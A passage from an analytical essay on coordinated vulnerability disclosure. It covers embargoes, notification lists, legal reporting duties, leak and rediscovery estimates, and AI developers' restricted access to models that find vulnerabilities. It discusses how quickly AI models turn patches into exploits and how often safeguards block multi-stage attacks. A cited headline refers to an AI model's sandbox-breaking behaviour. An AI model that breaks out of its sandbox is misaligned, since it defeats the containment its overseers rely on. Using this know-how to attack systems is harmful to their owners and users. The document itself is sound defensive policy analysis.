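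OpenSSL came to sell early notice, which lets a small firm in if it can afford the price. When OpenSSL removed its ban on such sales in May 2018, it said it had no plans to offer the service (*Changing the guiding principles in our Security Policy*, 2018). It later limited the offer to premium customers because each extra recipient makes a leak more likely and lengthens the notification process, which keeps the flaw secret for longer.

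The Linux kernel's security team avoids choosing whom to tell by telling nobody early. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, wrote in a message, *CVE-2026-31431* (Greg KH, 2026), that if the team notified anyone ahead of time, it would have to tell everyone about everything. He said the team's current policy was the only one that "all the legal/governmental agencies" had accepted, but did not name the agencies.

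Kroah-Hartman was answering a complaint about CopyFail, a flaw that let an ordinary user of a Linux machine take control of it. The kernel team had given it a severity score of 7.8 out of 10 about four days before it made the news. But the team scored 168 flaws that Saturday, some as high as 9.8, so CopyFail did not stand out. Solar Designer, the founder of Openwall, asked the team to give distributions a direct warning about a week before publishing such flaws, and Kroah-Hartman refused. The policy treats every distribution equally, but denies a useful warning to the people who deliver the fix to most users.

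### A project run by volunteers

Early notice also creates work. In May 2014, soon after Heartbleed, de Raadt declined to join another security mailing list because nobody at OpenBSD was paid to handle such messages, as his counterparts at companies were. When OpenSSL published its next serious flaw that June, OpenBSD had no advance notice, and its users waited some hours longer than most for a patch. De Raadt blamed the delay on the lack of notice, though his own refusal may have been part of the reason OpenBSD wasn't told.

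Secrecy is also awkward for a project that does everything in public. When a team from Rocky Linux applied to join the distributions' list in 2023, the developer Neal Gompa argued that no open community project could keep an embargo without private controls, which he considered contrary to how communities work (quoted in full in Linderud, 2023, *linux-distros list membership application*). His claim is too broad, since Debian is a volunteer project and has long been on the list. An open project can keep an embargo with a small private team, if someone has time to serve on it.

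That time is getting scarcer. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects, described their processes as "bursting at the seams" under the volume of reports. Publishing every report immediately would free maintainers from keeping flaws secret, but they might feel pressed to fix each one at once. GNOME rejected that option partly because this pressure would be unkind to them.

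Volunteers probably gain most from a short embargo that comes with a tested patch. Vanhoef partly did this for OpenBSD by sending a suggested fix with his report.

### Should governments hear early?

The main reason to tell governments is that they can prepare others. With a few days' notice, a response team can write accurate advice, which US-CERT had no time to do for Meltdown. It can also help operators of power grids or hospitals plan, so that a surprise disclosure doesn't pull their staff away from more urgent work.

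Vendors have another reason to refuse besides the fear of leaks. Governments can be both customers and regulators, as *Complex Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (Manion, 2018) explains. A company that sells in forty countries and warns only Washington gives the US government an advantage over its other government customers. If it warns all forty governments, it has little hope of keeping the flaw secret. An official who hears about a flaw early may also later help decide whether to investigate the vendor.

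A government might also use the flaw for spying before a patch exists. Christopher Soghoian worried about this in the case of warning US agencies of Heartbleed, and Sperling worried about CERT/CC partly for the same reason, since it belongs to a research centre sponsored by the US Department of Defense. Manion cited US-CERT's clean record on leaks, but that doesn't rule out spying, because an agency that secretly exploited a flaw would have no reason to leak it.

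Manion suggested several ways around the problem. Vendors could tell only those governments they trust to keep the embargo and use the information defensively. National response teams could agree on common terms for secrecy and sharing. A charity or company independent of any one government could also coordinate disclosure. He acknowledged that government involvement might itself discourage vendors from taking part.

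### What the law requires

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally informs its counterparts in other member states, but it may delay doing so on security grounds, for instance during a coordinated disclosure.

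This duty does not apply to an ordinary embargo unless someone has evidence of attacks. Given what they knew at the time, the DNS vendors in 2008, OpenSSL in 2014 and Intel in 2017 would not have had to report anything before publication. If attacks had begun during the embargo, they would have had a day to alert the authorities.

Under China's rules, in force since 1 September 2021, makers of network products must report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it, whether or not it has been used in an attack. The rules also forbid passing unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

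As a result, the choice of vendors now partly decides which governments find out. When Intel told Lenovo and Alibaba about Meltdown and Spectre, critics could only suspect that Beijing had learned of them too. Today a Chinese router maker would have to report a flaw in its own product to the ministry, so a finder who tells the company is in effect telling the Chinese state. If the finder leaves the company out, its customers, many of them outside China, will have no patch on the day of publication. A promise of secrecy from the company can't override the law, so the finder has to choose between ability to fix and trust.

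### Written rules or personal trust

Openwall sets nine unusually explicit conditions for joining the Linux distributions' private list. Among other things, a distribution must have users outside its own organisation and at least a year's public record of releasing fixes within 10 days of a flaw becoming public. Openwall reasons that a distribution that takes much longer would not help its users by hearing a week or two earlier. A distribution that only repackages another's work must show that membership would get its own fixes out sooner. Members must also share the work of running the list. A member that leaks must tell the reporter and the list immediately, investigate how far the information spread, and report back.

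The ninth condition is that someone on the list, or an outsider long active on oss-security, must vouch for a representative of the applicant. But this is only one of nine conditions, and applications are discussed in public, where a rejected applicant can dispute the reasons.

OpenSSL uses the same list to decide which operating systems to notify. It also notifies open-source projects derived from its code if they have many users and agree to do the same for OpenSSL. The FIRST guidelines advise companies to build relationships and trust before a crisis, but set no entry test.

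Personal trust is faster than a rule and can take account of things a rule misses, such as whether a particular engineer has kept secrets before. It also favours people who already know each other. Writing about Heartbleed, Unangst asked whether recipients had been chosen by "who needed to know or who you needed to know". The question was fair, because CloudFlare heard through an engineer's friend. An outsider can't tell whether a company missing from such a chain was judged untrustworthy or just didn't know anyone in it.

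Written rules help only the kinds of organisation they were written for. The distributions' list doesn't admit web hosts that don't make an operating system, so these hosts still depend heavily on personal contacts.

### Announcing a date but not the flaw

Some of these conflicts ease if more people get a warning without the details. Eronen of NCSC-FI suggested this after Heartbleed, and OpenSSL now gives such warnings before its security releases. In July 2025 Google's Project Zero began a trial in which it announces the vendor, the affected product and the expiry date of the 90-day deadline within a week of reporting a flaw. It hoped that downstream vendors would watch for the fix and adopt it sooner.

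Such notices give a volunteer project the same warning as Amazon and don't require trusting anyone. They are safer than the 2008 DNS announcement, which came with a patch that others could study. OpenSSL's notice comes before the patch, so an attacker has to search the whole library. Project Zero's notice is riskier for a small product because there is less code to search, and it gives attackers up to 90 days to look.

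The warning is also much less useful than the details. In October 2022 OpenSSL announced an upcoming release to fix a flaw it rated critical. Shawn Webb of HardenedBSD, a variant of FreeBSD, asked on oss-security whether CERT/CC could help coordinate a response. Heinrich (2022), in *Forthcoming OpenSSL Releases*, referred him to OpenSSL's notification policy. Webb knew when the fix was due but had nothing to test. OpenSSL lowered the rating to high on the day of release, so some of the preparation had been for a more serious flaw than the actual one.

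In 2016, a website about flaws in ImageMagick, a widely used image-processing program, published workarounds without clearly explaining the underlying problem. Unangst thought this left defenders believing they were safe, with no way to check, while attackers could follow the hints to the flaw. This kind of partial notice is worse than giving only a date, which doesn't lead anyone to think they have fixed something.

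### React2Shell: warning the hosts first

On 29 November 2025 Lachlan Davidson reported a flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites, to Meta, which had created it. An attacker could send a specially written request and, without logging in, run code on many servers that used React. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. The patch and public announcement came on 3 December (Davidson 2025, *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*).

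Before then, the companies working on the fix also warned large hosting and network companies. These companies couldn't repair their customers' websites but could filter out requests that looked like the attack, so they qualified by reach alone. According to Vercel's *our million dollar hacker challenge for react2shell*, the group included Amazon's cloud business, Google, Microsoft, Cloudflare, Netlify, Fastly and Deno. Vercel maintains Next.js, a popular framework built on React, and runs a hosting service, so it was warning some of its competitors.

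The providers had two to four days' notice, depending on the source. CyberScoop's *Inside Vercel’s sleep-deprived race to contain React2Shell* describes Vercel starting to coordinate within hours of Davidson's report. A timeline in breached.company's *Critical Security Advisory* (2025), a less reliable source, says the work with hosts started on 1 December.

The warning gave many sites some protection that their owners did not have to arrange. Cloudflare (2025) announced on the day of publication that it was already protecting every customer whose React traffic passed through its firewall, including those on free plans. This partly answers the fairness objection, since hobbyists got the same filter as banks. Vercel later claimed to have blocked more than 6 million attempts against sites still running vulnerable versions of Next.js. That is the company's own figure, and some of the attempts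 might have failed anyway.

The filters could be bypassed, as React (2025) had implied by telling users to update immediately and not depend on them. Vercel offered $50,000 for each new way past its firewall and paid $1 million for 20, any of which an attacker might have found first. One of Cloudflare's attempts to counter the attacks caused a widespread outage, according to Security Boulevard's *Cloudflare Forces Widespread Outage to Mitigate Exploitation of Maximum Severity Vulnerability* (2025).

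Sites not covered by the filters got no head start. Some groups seem to have attacked within hours of the announcement, and a working public exploit was circulating after about 30 hours. According to Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief*, attackers narrowed their lists of targets by details such as site icons and geographic region before trying to break in. A few days after publication, the internet monitoring group Shadowserver counted 77,664 still-vulnerable addresses. By mid-December, the security firm Palo Alto Networks had confirmed that the attacks affected more than 60 organisations.

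The early warning probably prevented many compromises in the first days, when most owners had not yet patched. The size of this benefit is unknown because nobody has published a comparison of break-ins at sites behind the warned providers with those at other sites. The warning did not help people who ran their own servers. A public notice on 1 December that a critical React release was two days away might have helped them get staff ready, but it would also have pointed attackers towards React before a patch existed.

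Vercel's chief technology officer, Talha Tariq, was not satisfied with how the providers were chosen. He had relied on personal relationships with security leaders at Google, Microsoft, Amazon and elsewhere, and he told CyberScoop that the industry needed a more sustainable method. A hosting company whose staff did not know any of the coordinators could have used the same filters to protect its customers, but it would probably have learned of the flaw at the same time as the attackers.

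## How embargoes end early: leaks, inference and rediscovery

Finders and vendors who limit whom they tell are mostly worried about a leak. But an embargo can end early in four ways:

- Leak: an informed party discloses the flaw, deliberately or by accident.
- Inference: an outsider works out the flaw from a patch, an announcement or some other public trace.
- Rediscovery: someone who was not told finds the same flaw independently.
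- Breaking ranks: an informed party publishes early because it fears one of the other three.

In 2008 a leak ended the secrecy about the DNS flaw, when a Matasano post confirmed what Flake had inferred. In 2014 OpenSSL disclosed Heartbleed early after it learned that Codenomicon had rediscovered the flaw. The Meltdown and Spectre embargo ended early in January 2018, when The Register reported what outsiders had inferred from public Linux patches.

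Telling fewer people makes a leak less likely, but it does little against inference or rediscovery.

Leaks are often mundane. CERT/CC's *Intentional or Accidental Leaks* gives as examples an email copied to the wrong person and someone who talks too much at a conference, and treats malice as rare. Even a partial leak can be serious, because a determined person who knows only that a certain component has a flaw can sometimes find it. CERT/CC advises participants to consider publishing earlier after a partial leak. Once the flaw itself is public, it advises them to end the embargo immediately and publish whatever guidance they have, even if the fix isn't ready. By this standard, a party that publishes early may be doing the right thing if it has good reason to fear a leak.

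### How parties and weeks combine

In a simple model, each informed party has the same small chance, p, of leaking in any given week, independently of the others. One party keeps the secret for one week with probability 1 − p, so n parties keep it for w weeks with probability (1 − p)^(nw). The risk of a leak therefore grows with both the number of parties and the length of the embargo.

The inputs below are invented, except for the size and length of the embargo in the second row. Those come from the 2008 DNS embargo, in which CERT/CC contacted about 150 vendors and the secret had to last 14 weeks. The leak rate is 0.1 per cent a week for each party.

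| Parties | Weeks | Party-weeks | Chance that nobody leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 | 260 | 77% |
| 150 | 14 | 2,100 | 12% |
| 150 | 1 | 150 | 86% |

The risk of a leak depends only on the number of parties multiplied by the number of weeks they hold the secret. For ten parties over half a year, that product is 10 × 26 = 260. At the same risk, 150 parties can hold the secret for only 260 ÷ 150 weeks, or about 12 days. This is the reasoning behind Manion's rule that broader cases require shorter embargoes.

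CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* does a similar calculation that leaves out time. If each party has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking during a case, ten parties keep the secret 99 per cent of the time, 100 parties 90 per cent and 1,000 parties 37 per cent. Some real cases are larger still. CERT/CC notified 1,643 vendors about a 2021 flaw in Log4j, a logging component used in many Java programs, and thinks it missed more than a few. At the same rate, a secret shared with that many vendors would have a 19 per cent chance of lasting. CERT/CC would rather shorten the embargo than notify fewer vendors, because reaching every affected vendor requires telling many of them.

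The model omits several factors that change the result, including that parties are told at different times. If 16 parties knew the DNS secret for the first three weeks, and the 67 vendors on CERT/CC's two main notification dates knew it for the remaining 11 weeks, the chance of the secret surviving rises from 12 to 46 per cent. Intel's practice of telling a core group first and customers later reduces party-weeks in the same way.

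Parties also differ in how likely they are to leak. Suppose 149 careful companies each have a 0.01 per cent chance of leaking in a week, and one careless company has a 5 per cent chance. Over 14 weeks, the chance that at least one of the 149 leaks is 19 per cent, and the chance that the careless one does is 51 per cent. Removing the careless company would then reduce the risk of a leak more than removing all the others, so it is worth spending more effort on vetting candidates than on limiting their number.

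Finally, leaks may be correlated. An intruder who can read a shared mailing list endangers the secret whether the list has 20 members or 200, so adding members matters less than the model implies.

### What is known about leaks

CERT/CC's record suggests that the invented rate of 0.1 per cent a week is too high for most cases. Manion's "few leaks" in 30 years and tens of thousands of cases might mean three in 20,000. If CERT/CC told just one organisation in each case, six weeks before publication, the leak rate would be 0.0025 per cent a week, a fortieth of the invented rate. At that lower rate, 150 parties would keep a secret for 14 weeks about 95 per cent of the time, so the DNS vendors' success in 2008, which looks lucky at the invented rate, would be ordinary.

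Meltdown and Spectre also point to a lower leak rate, at least per person. If a thousand of the people working on them had each had a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking in a given week, the chance of the secret lasting the 22 weeks until public signs appeared would have been less than one in a billion. But employees of the same company share rules, training and a reason to stay silent, so it makes more sense to count companies than people.

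CERT/CC's record counts only leaks that someone noticed, so the true rate may be higher.

Through its Active Protections Program, Microsoft tells selected security companies about flaws shortly before it releases the patches, so that their products can detect attacks. Information from the programme leaked in 2012. Two years later, Gray cited the leak in the Illawarra Mercury when he complained that advance-notice schemes always leak. In 2025 Microsoft limited what Chinese firms in the programme could receive.

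A standing programme is more likely to leak than a single embargo because each new secret repeats the risk. In the model, 150 parties have an 86 per cent chance of keeping a secret for one week. If they receive a new secret every month, their chance of getting through a year without a leak is 17 per cent. Microsoft's restriction on Chinese firms also fits the point about careless members, since it reduced what some recipients got without closing the programme to everyone.

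### Two estimates of rediscovery

Rediscovery limits how long any embargo can last, however discreet its members are. In 2017, two American teams tried to measure how often vulnerabilities are rediscovered and got different results.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) of the RAND Corporation studied 207 exploits that a private group had developed between 2002 and 2016. They wanted to know whether governments that stockpile secret flaws could expect others to find them. If an owner checked the collection every year and discarded the exploits whose flaws outsiders had since made public, they would discard a median of 5.76 per cent each time. With checks every 90 days, the median would be 0.87 per cent. If the owner never discarded any, about 40 per cent of the collection would rely on publicly known flaws after 14 years.

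The 5.76 per cent figure has become the standard low estimate, but the same report also supports a higher one. For a subset of 127 exploits, Ablon and Bogart estimated that a flaw lasted 6.9 years on average before an outsider disclosed it, assuming a constant risk of disclosure. That implies that about 13 per cent become public each year. The two figures differ partly because the subset leaves out flaws in abandoned products and flaws that programmers removed without noticing them. The lower figure is also a median, which intervals with few disclosures pull down. When the checks are 30 days apart, the median is zero.

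The security writer Hanno Böck had a more basic objection. Measuring how often other people find the same flaw would require seeing everything they have all found, including what they keep to themselves. Ablon and Bogart could see only the flaws that became public, so their figure is a lower limit.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted duplicate reports instead. They collected 2,679 records of serious flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, and counted a flaw as rediscovered if a second, independent party had also reported it, normally before the fix was public. The overall rate was 12.7 per cent:

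- Android: 21.9 per cent of 352 flaws
- Firefox: 14.0 per cent of 472
- Chrome: 10.8 per cent of 1,798
- OpenSSL: 3.5 per cent of 57

The abstract of their first version, which Schneier quoted in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, gave a higher rate of 15 to 20 per cent within a year. The team then found that some of the Chrome duplicates came from Google's own automatic testing tool, or from one person reporting twice, and removed them. Other errors make the rate too low. OpenSSL's records credit only Google's Neel Mehta with finding Heartbleed, so the best-known rediscovery is missing from the data.

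The two studies' results differ partly because they observed different people. Browser and phone bugs attract many hunters, who often use similar tools and hope for a reward. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private exploit developers look for different flaws and use different techniques, so they find the same flaws as public hunters less often. The studies also counted different events. Herr and colleagues count a second report sent privately to Google as a rediscovery, while Ablon and Bogart count a flaw in the RAND data only once it becomes public.

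The higher estimate is more useful for judging embargoes because it covers the same period as an embargo, from the first private report to the public fix. In Chrome, 6.9 per cent of flaws had a second reporter within a month. In the model, that rate adds as much risk as 16 more parties, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking in a given week. RAND's yearly figure adds about as much risk as one such party. Neither study could include criminals or spies who find a flaw and say nothing.

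A second report of a vulnerability does not have to end the embargo. If the second finder tells the vendor, the vendor can ask them to keep it secret until the agreed date, as Intel could when the Graz team wrote to it in December 2017.

### Do AI tools find the same flaws?

If many people run similar models over the same code, they may find the same flaws at about the same time. Tests published in 2026 give this some support.

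*HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether AI models could rediscover flaws that another AI system had first found in heavily reviewed software. Across all runs, the models found most of the flaws, but no single run did. Repeated scans found more, and dividing the same number of scans among different models found more still, because the models missed partly different flaws.

A smaller test, *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), used six flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected partners. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found three of the six in 18 attempts, for a total of about $61. Claude Opus 4.7 found one in 18 attempts.

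These results probably overstate how often finders would collide in practice. *HoF-Bench* gave the models the files that contained the flaws, while a real searcher has to decide where to look in a much larger body of code. But an attacker doesn't need a model that succeeds every time, because repeating the search costs only a few dollars an attempt.

According to *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that surveys AI's effect on vulnerability research, Linux maintainers now ask finders to treat any bug found with a language model as already public. Presumably they think someone else's model can find it too. The preprint also reports that in October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo ended.

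The PHP case resembles what critics of long embargoes fear, but one case can't show that collisions have become more common. Two teams found Heartbleed within two weeks of each other in 2014, long before these tools existed.

Collisions may not rise steeply, because their frequency depends on how many flaws remain to be found as well as on how many people are looking. Organisations published 89,749 official vulnerability records from January to October 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Among records that name a finder, the number of different finders rose 2.6 times. If flaws are plentiful, even many more finders will mostly find different ones, and Lbath and colleagues saw no sign that flaws were running out.

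People outside the vendors can't easily tell how often different researchers find the same flaw, because the reports are private. *MobileCybench* (2026), which reported flaws in mobile apps to their maintainers, explains that its researchers could not see whether someone else had privately reported the same flaw. A vendor could provide better evidence than any of these benchmarks by publishing how many duplicate reports it receives and how many days apart they arrive.

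### From patch to exploit

AI may matter even more for inferring flaws from patches. In 2008 de Boer needed 51 hours to work out the DNS flaw. The private developers in the RAND study took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw they had already found into a finished exploit.

Models have done similar work much faster. Lbath and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote exploits for browser engines from public patches within hours. GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, developed attacks against six releases of Firefox using only what was public when each release came out. The second result matters more for defenders, because restricting access to a model doesn't help once a comparable one is freely available.

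Outside these demonstrations, attackers don't yet seem to have become faster. Lbath and colleagues measured the delay between a flaw's public record and its appearance in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. Among flaws listed within 90 days, the median was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Between 24 and 30 per cent were listed on or before the day of the record, with no trend. Public exploit code took longer to appear in 2026, with a median of five days, compared with one or two days in 2020–25.

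The security company Mandiant reports that the average time between a patch and the first observed attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to minus seven days in 2025, meaning that attacks came before the patch on average. But the average had already fallen to five days by 2023, before AI systems were finding flaws in real software.

The catalogue lists only attacks that someone detected and confirmed, so it might miss a careful attacker with a fast new method. Attackers may also have had little reason to hurry, because many organisations patch so slowly that an exploit written in a week still works. Lbath and colleagues think the records can't yet show whether defenders have kept pace or attackers have not adopted the tools at scale.

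Even so, the demonstrations weaken the 2008 method of withholding the details, which works only while it takes longer to reverse engineer a patch than to install it. Deployment is still slow. By one estimate that Lbath and colleagues cite, a patch for desktop software can take more than six months to reach 90 per cent of a company's machines. If an exploit takes a few hours to build, withholding the details for 30 days will protect people mainly from attackers who don't use a capable model.

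### What this does to disclosure periods

The usual 90-day period is based on the assumption that a second finder is unlikely to turn up before the fix is ready. GNOME and CPANSec have already cut their periods to 30 and 14 days. The model supports these cuts in principle, because a shorter period leaves less time for a leak.

Shortening an embargo may reduce the risk of rediscovery less than it seems to. Herr and colleagues found that over 60 per cent of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android happened within a month of the first report. A project that cuts its deadline from 90 days to 30 would therefore still face most of the duplicates it faced before. Part of this pattern comes from the method, because a flaw fixed in the first month can't receive a duplicate report in the third. But the finding suggests that 30 days is still a long time if several people are searching the same code.

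Shorter periods also depend on vendors fixing flaws sooner, and the evidence that they can is mixed. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes on researchers' reports, gives vendors 120 days. In the sample that Lbath and colleagues studied, the yearly median time to fix a flaw stayed between 96 and 119 days from 2016 to 2026. Vendors may have needed that long, or they may have worked to the deadline. Chrome's developers took a median of 16 to 26 days to fix flaws when the report named an AI system as the finder, so at least one well-staffed team can work much faster.

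Volunteer maintainers may not manage this. When AI companies send them reports in bulk, most go unfixed. Anthropic sent 3,216 reports directly to outside maintainers, and 165 had a fix by November 2026. At least one model can find each of the unfixed flaws, so a long embargo would give other people with similar models time to find them too. A strict deadline would mean publishing most of them without a patch.

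## What AI developers now give selected defenders

Many of the reports reaching volunteer maintainers come from Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations in April 2026 and published very little about the flaws it had already found. An early access programme restricts use of the model, and ordinary coordinated disclosure covers the vulnerabilities people find with it.

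The developer alone decides who may use the model, and it can attach conditions or withdraw access. How a vulnerability is handled depends on whose code contains it. If Cisco uses the model to find a flaw in its own router software, Cisco is both finder and vendor and can write the patch before telling anyone. If Anthropic finds a flaw in an open-source library, it has to report it to the library's maintainers, who may never have used the model. A hospital in the programme can search its own code, but membership doesn't entitle it to early notice of a flaw that Microsoft has found in Windows. A volunteer maintainer outside the programme might receive a report about his library but be unable to use the model to look for more flaws.

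### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the programme on 7 April with 11 outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. Some partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

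Anthropic wanted these organisations to find and fix flaws in their most important systems before models of similar ability spread to people who would misuse them. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally, because it lacked safeguards good enough to block the model's most dangerous outputs. Lyngaas's CNN article *Anthropic's latest AI model could let hackers carry out attacks* quotes Logan Graham of Anthropic as saying, "We did not feel comfortable releasing this generally."

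Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in credits for using the model, after which they would pay for it. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which the announcement did not list, before getting access. The new group included power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware companies, which Anthropic said were not well represented in the first group. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people.

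That brought the total to about 200 organisations. In the same announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It also expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so the partners' head start would be short.

Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5, to selected organisations later in June. The US government then issued an export control directive to suspend all access to it. By late August Anthropic was widening access through security companies that build the model into their own products, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Anthropic also offered $35 million in credits to help open-source developers fix vulnerabilities.

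### Three tiers from October

Anthropic also ran a Cyber Verification Program, which gave vetted security professionals its ordinary models with fewer safeguards. On 6 October it merged the two programmes into one with three tiers. The table is based on Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
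| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, finding and confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations of any size, and individuals such as open-source maintainers | A few days |
| Red Team Access | Also authorised penetration testing, in which testers simulate an attack | Organisations only | A few weeks |
| Specialized Access | Testing systems such as power grids, flight software and interbank transfers | Verified organisations authorised to test them | Together with the US government |

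Existing Glasswing members move into Specialized Access, which has the fewest blocks. All three tiers include Mythos models, so a volunteer maintainer can now apply to use the same model as Microsoft, but with more requests blocked. In Anthropic's tests on a set of multi-stage attacks, the safeguards blocked 46 of 50 attempts with Defense Access. With Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of 50, the same rate as with no safeguards. Defense Access is therefore of little use to a maintainer who wants to run a complete attack on a copy of his own system.

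Organisations in the programme must let Anthropic keep their data so that it can watch for misuse, although Anthropic planned to offer an option without data retention later in the autumn. The retained data may include details of customers' unpatched flaws, which would make Anthropic an attractive target for intruders.

On 9 November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 to verified organisations and Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with different safeguards, to the public. When Fable's safeguards block a cybersecurity request, an older model answers instead. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that companies with a Claude Enterprise subscription can also use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a code-scanning product, without joining the verification programme. In April the selected organisations had a model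 that nobody else could use, but by November their advantage was mainly permission to use the shared model in ways the public could not.

In Anthropic's own test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent, and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched off rediscovered 81.3 per cent. The difference may be larger for unknown vulnerabilities, since either model's training data might have included some of the published ones.

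### What partners say they found

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reported the first results. In about a month, the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they or Anthropic rated high or critical. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

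By October the claimed total had grown to at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities found between April and July, more than 33,000 of them high or critical in severity. Todd reports that this figure comes from a survey of only some of the partners, and that fewer than half of those surveyed disclosed how many they had patched.

No outsider has checked either total. The flaws are mostly in the partners' own code, and the partners have good reason not to describe the unpatched ones. But they could publish how many they have fixed without endangering anyone, and most haven't. In April, CNN could not verify Anthropic's original claim of "thousands" of flaws. That month VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, found 40 public vulnerability records crediting Anthropic's researchers, only one of which explicitly credited Glasswing.

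### What happened to the open-source flaws

Anthropic has published much more about the open-source projects it scans itself. It normally discloses a vulnerability 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available if the patch comes first. The 45 days give users time to install the patch, which is also why Kaminsky wanted 30 days in 2008.

Until then, Anthropic publishes only a hash of each finding, a string of characters computed from the details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match. Anthropic (2026) keeps the running totals on a public dashboard, which stood as follows on 2 November:

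| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly, without the same check | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Most of the candidates have not been checked. The firms confirmed 94 per cent of those they reviewed, but Anthropic hired the firms, and "confirmed" includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of the totals fell between October and November because the company had counted many reported findings more than once. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, although patches take time to appear.

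By that measure, progress is slow. When the dashboard first appeared, Openwall (2026) noted that, as of 22 May, maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 vulnerabilities reported to them, or 6 per cent. By November they had patched 12 per cent of a much larger total, but the number of reported flaws still unpatched had tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

Maintainers seem to fix a much larger share of reviewed reports than of unreviewed ones. The 165 fixes that Lbath and colleagues counted amount to 5 per cent of the direct reports. If the other 464 patches came from reviewed reports, maintainers had fixed a quarter of those. Better reports probably explain some of the difference, but Anthropic also sends the most serious flaws for review first, and maintainers would presumably fix those sooner anyway.

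Many flaws are also still waiting to be reported to maintainers. The firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 findings after review. Some of the remaining 4,147 are duplicates or may have reached maintainers another way, but Anthropic acknowledges that it and the firms know of many real bugs that they haven't had the capacity to report. The maintainers who could patch those bugs don't know about them, just as OpenSSL's developers didn't know about Heartbleed in March 2014, when Google had already patched its own servers.

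### Outside checks

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the public ledger for VulnCheck after an update in late August. He found 202 findings marked as fixed, although Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. If partners relied on Claude's ratings, their own engineers might rate far fewer than the reported 10,000 findings as high or critical.

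Garrity also calculated that only 0.8 per cent of all findings had been fixed. That figure is too harsh, because most of the 26,153 findings it counts were candidates that nobody had yet reviewed or reported. Even so, maintainers had patched 18 of the published findings before Anthropic reported them. In an earlier check, VulnCheck described an OpenSSL flaw that another company, AISLE, had found and helped fix well before Anthropic's report.

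In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), on his blog Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier called it a big problem that Anthropic withheld details and asked people to trust it. He also found it strange that almost none of the flaws had a patch. Maintainers' lack of time explains much of the shortage of patches, and the disclosure period explains some of the secrecy.

Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic's evidence that Mythos is superior includes a UK AI Security Institute report that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. That test measures how well a model carries out attacks, not how well it finds vulnerabilities, so Schneier and Anthropic could both be right.

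According to Todd, Garrity found in September that attackers had exploited two of 300 vulnerabilities discovered by Anthropic or Project Glasswing. This is about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general.

### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI started with identity checks instead of a list of partners. In February 2026 it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which let individuals verify their identity through an automated process and offered some organisations a limited partnership. In April it began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. It also released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model that refuses fewer security requests and can look for flaws in compiled software without the source code.

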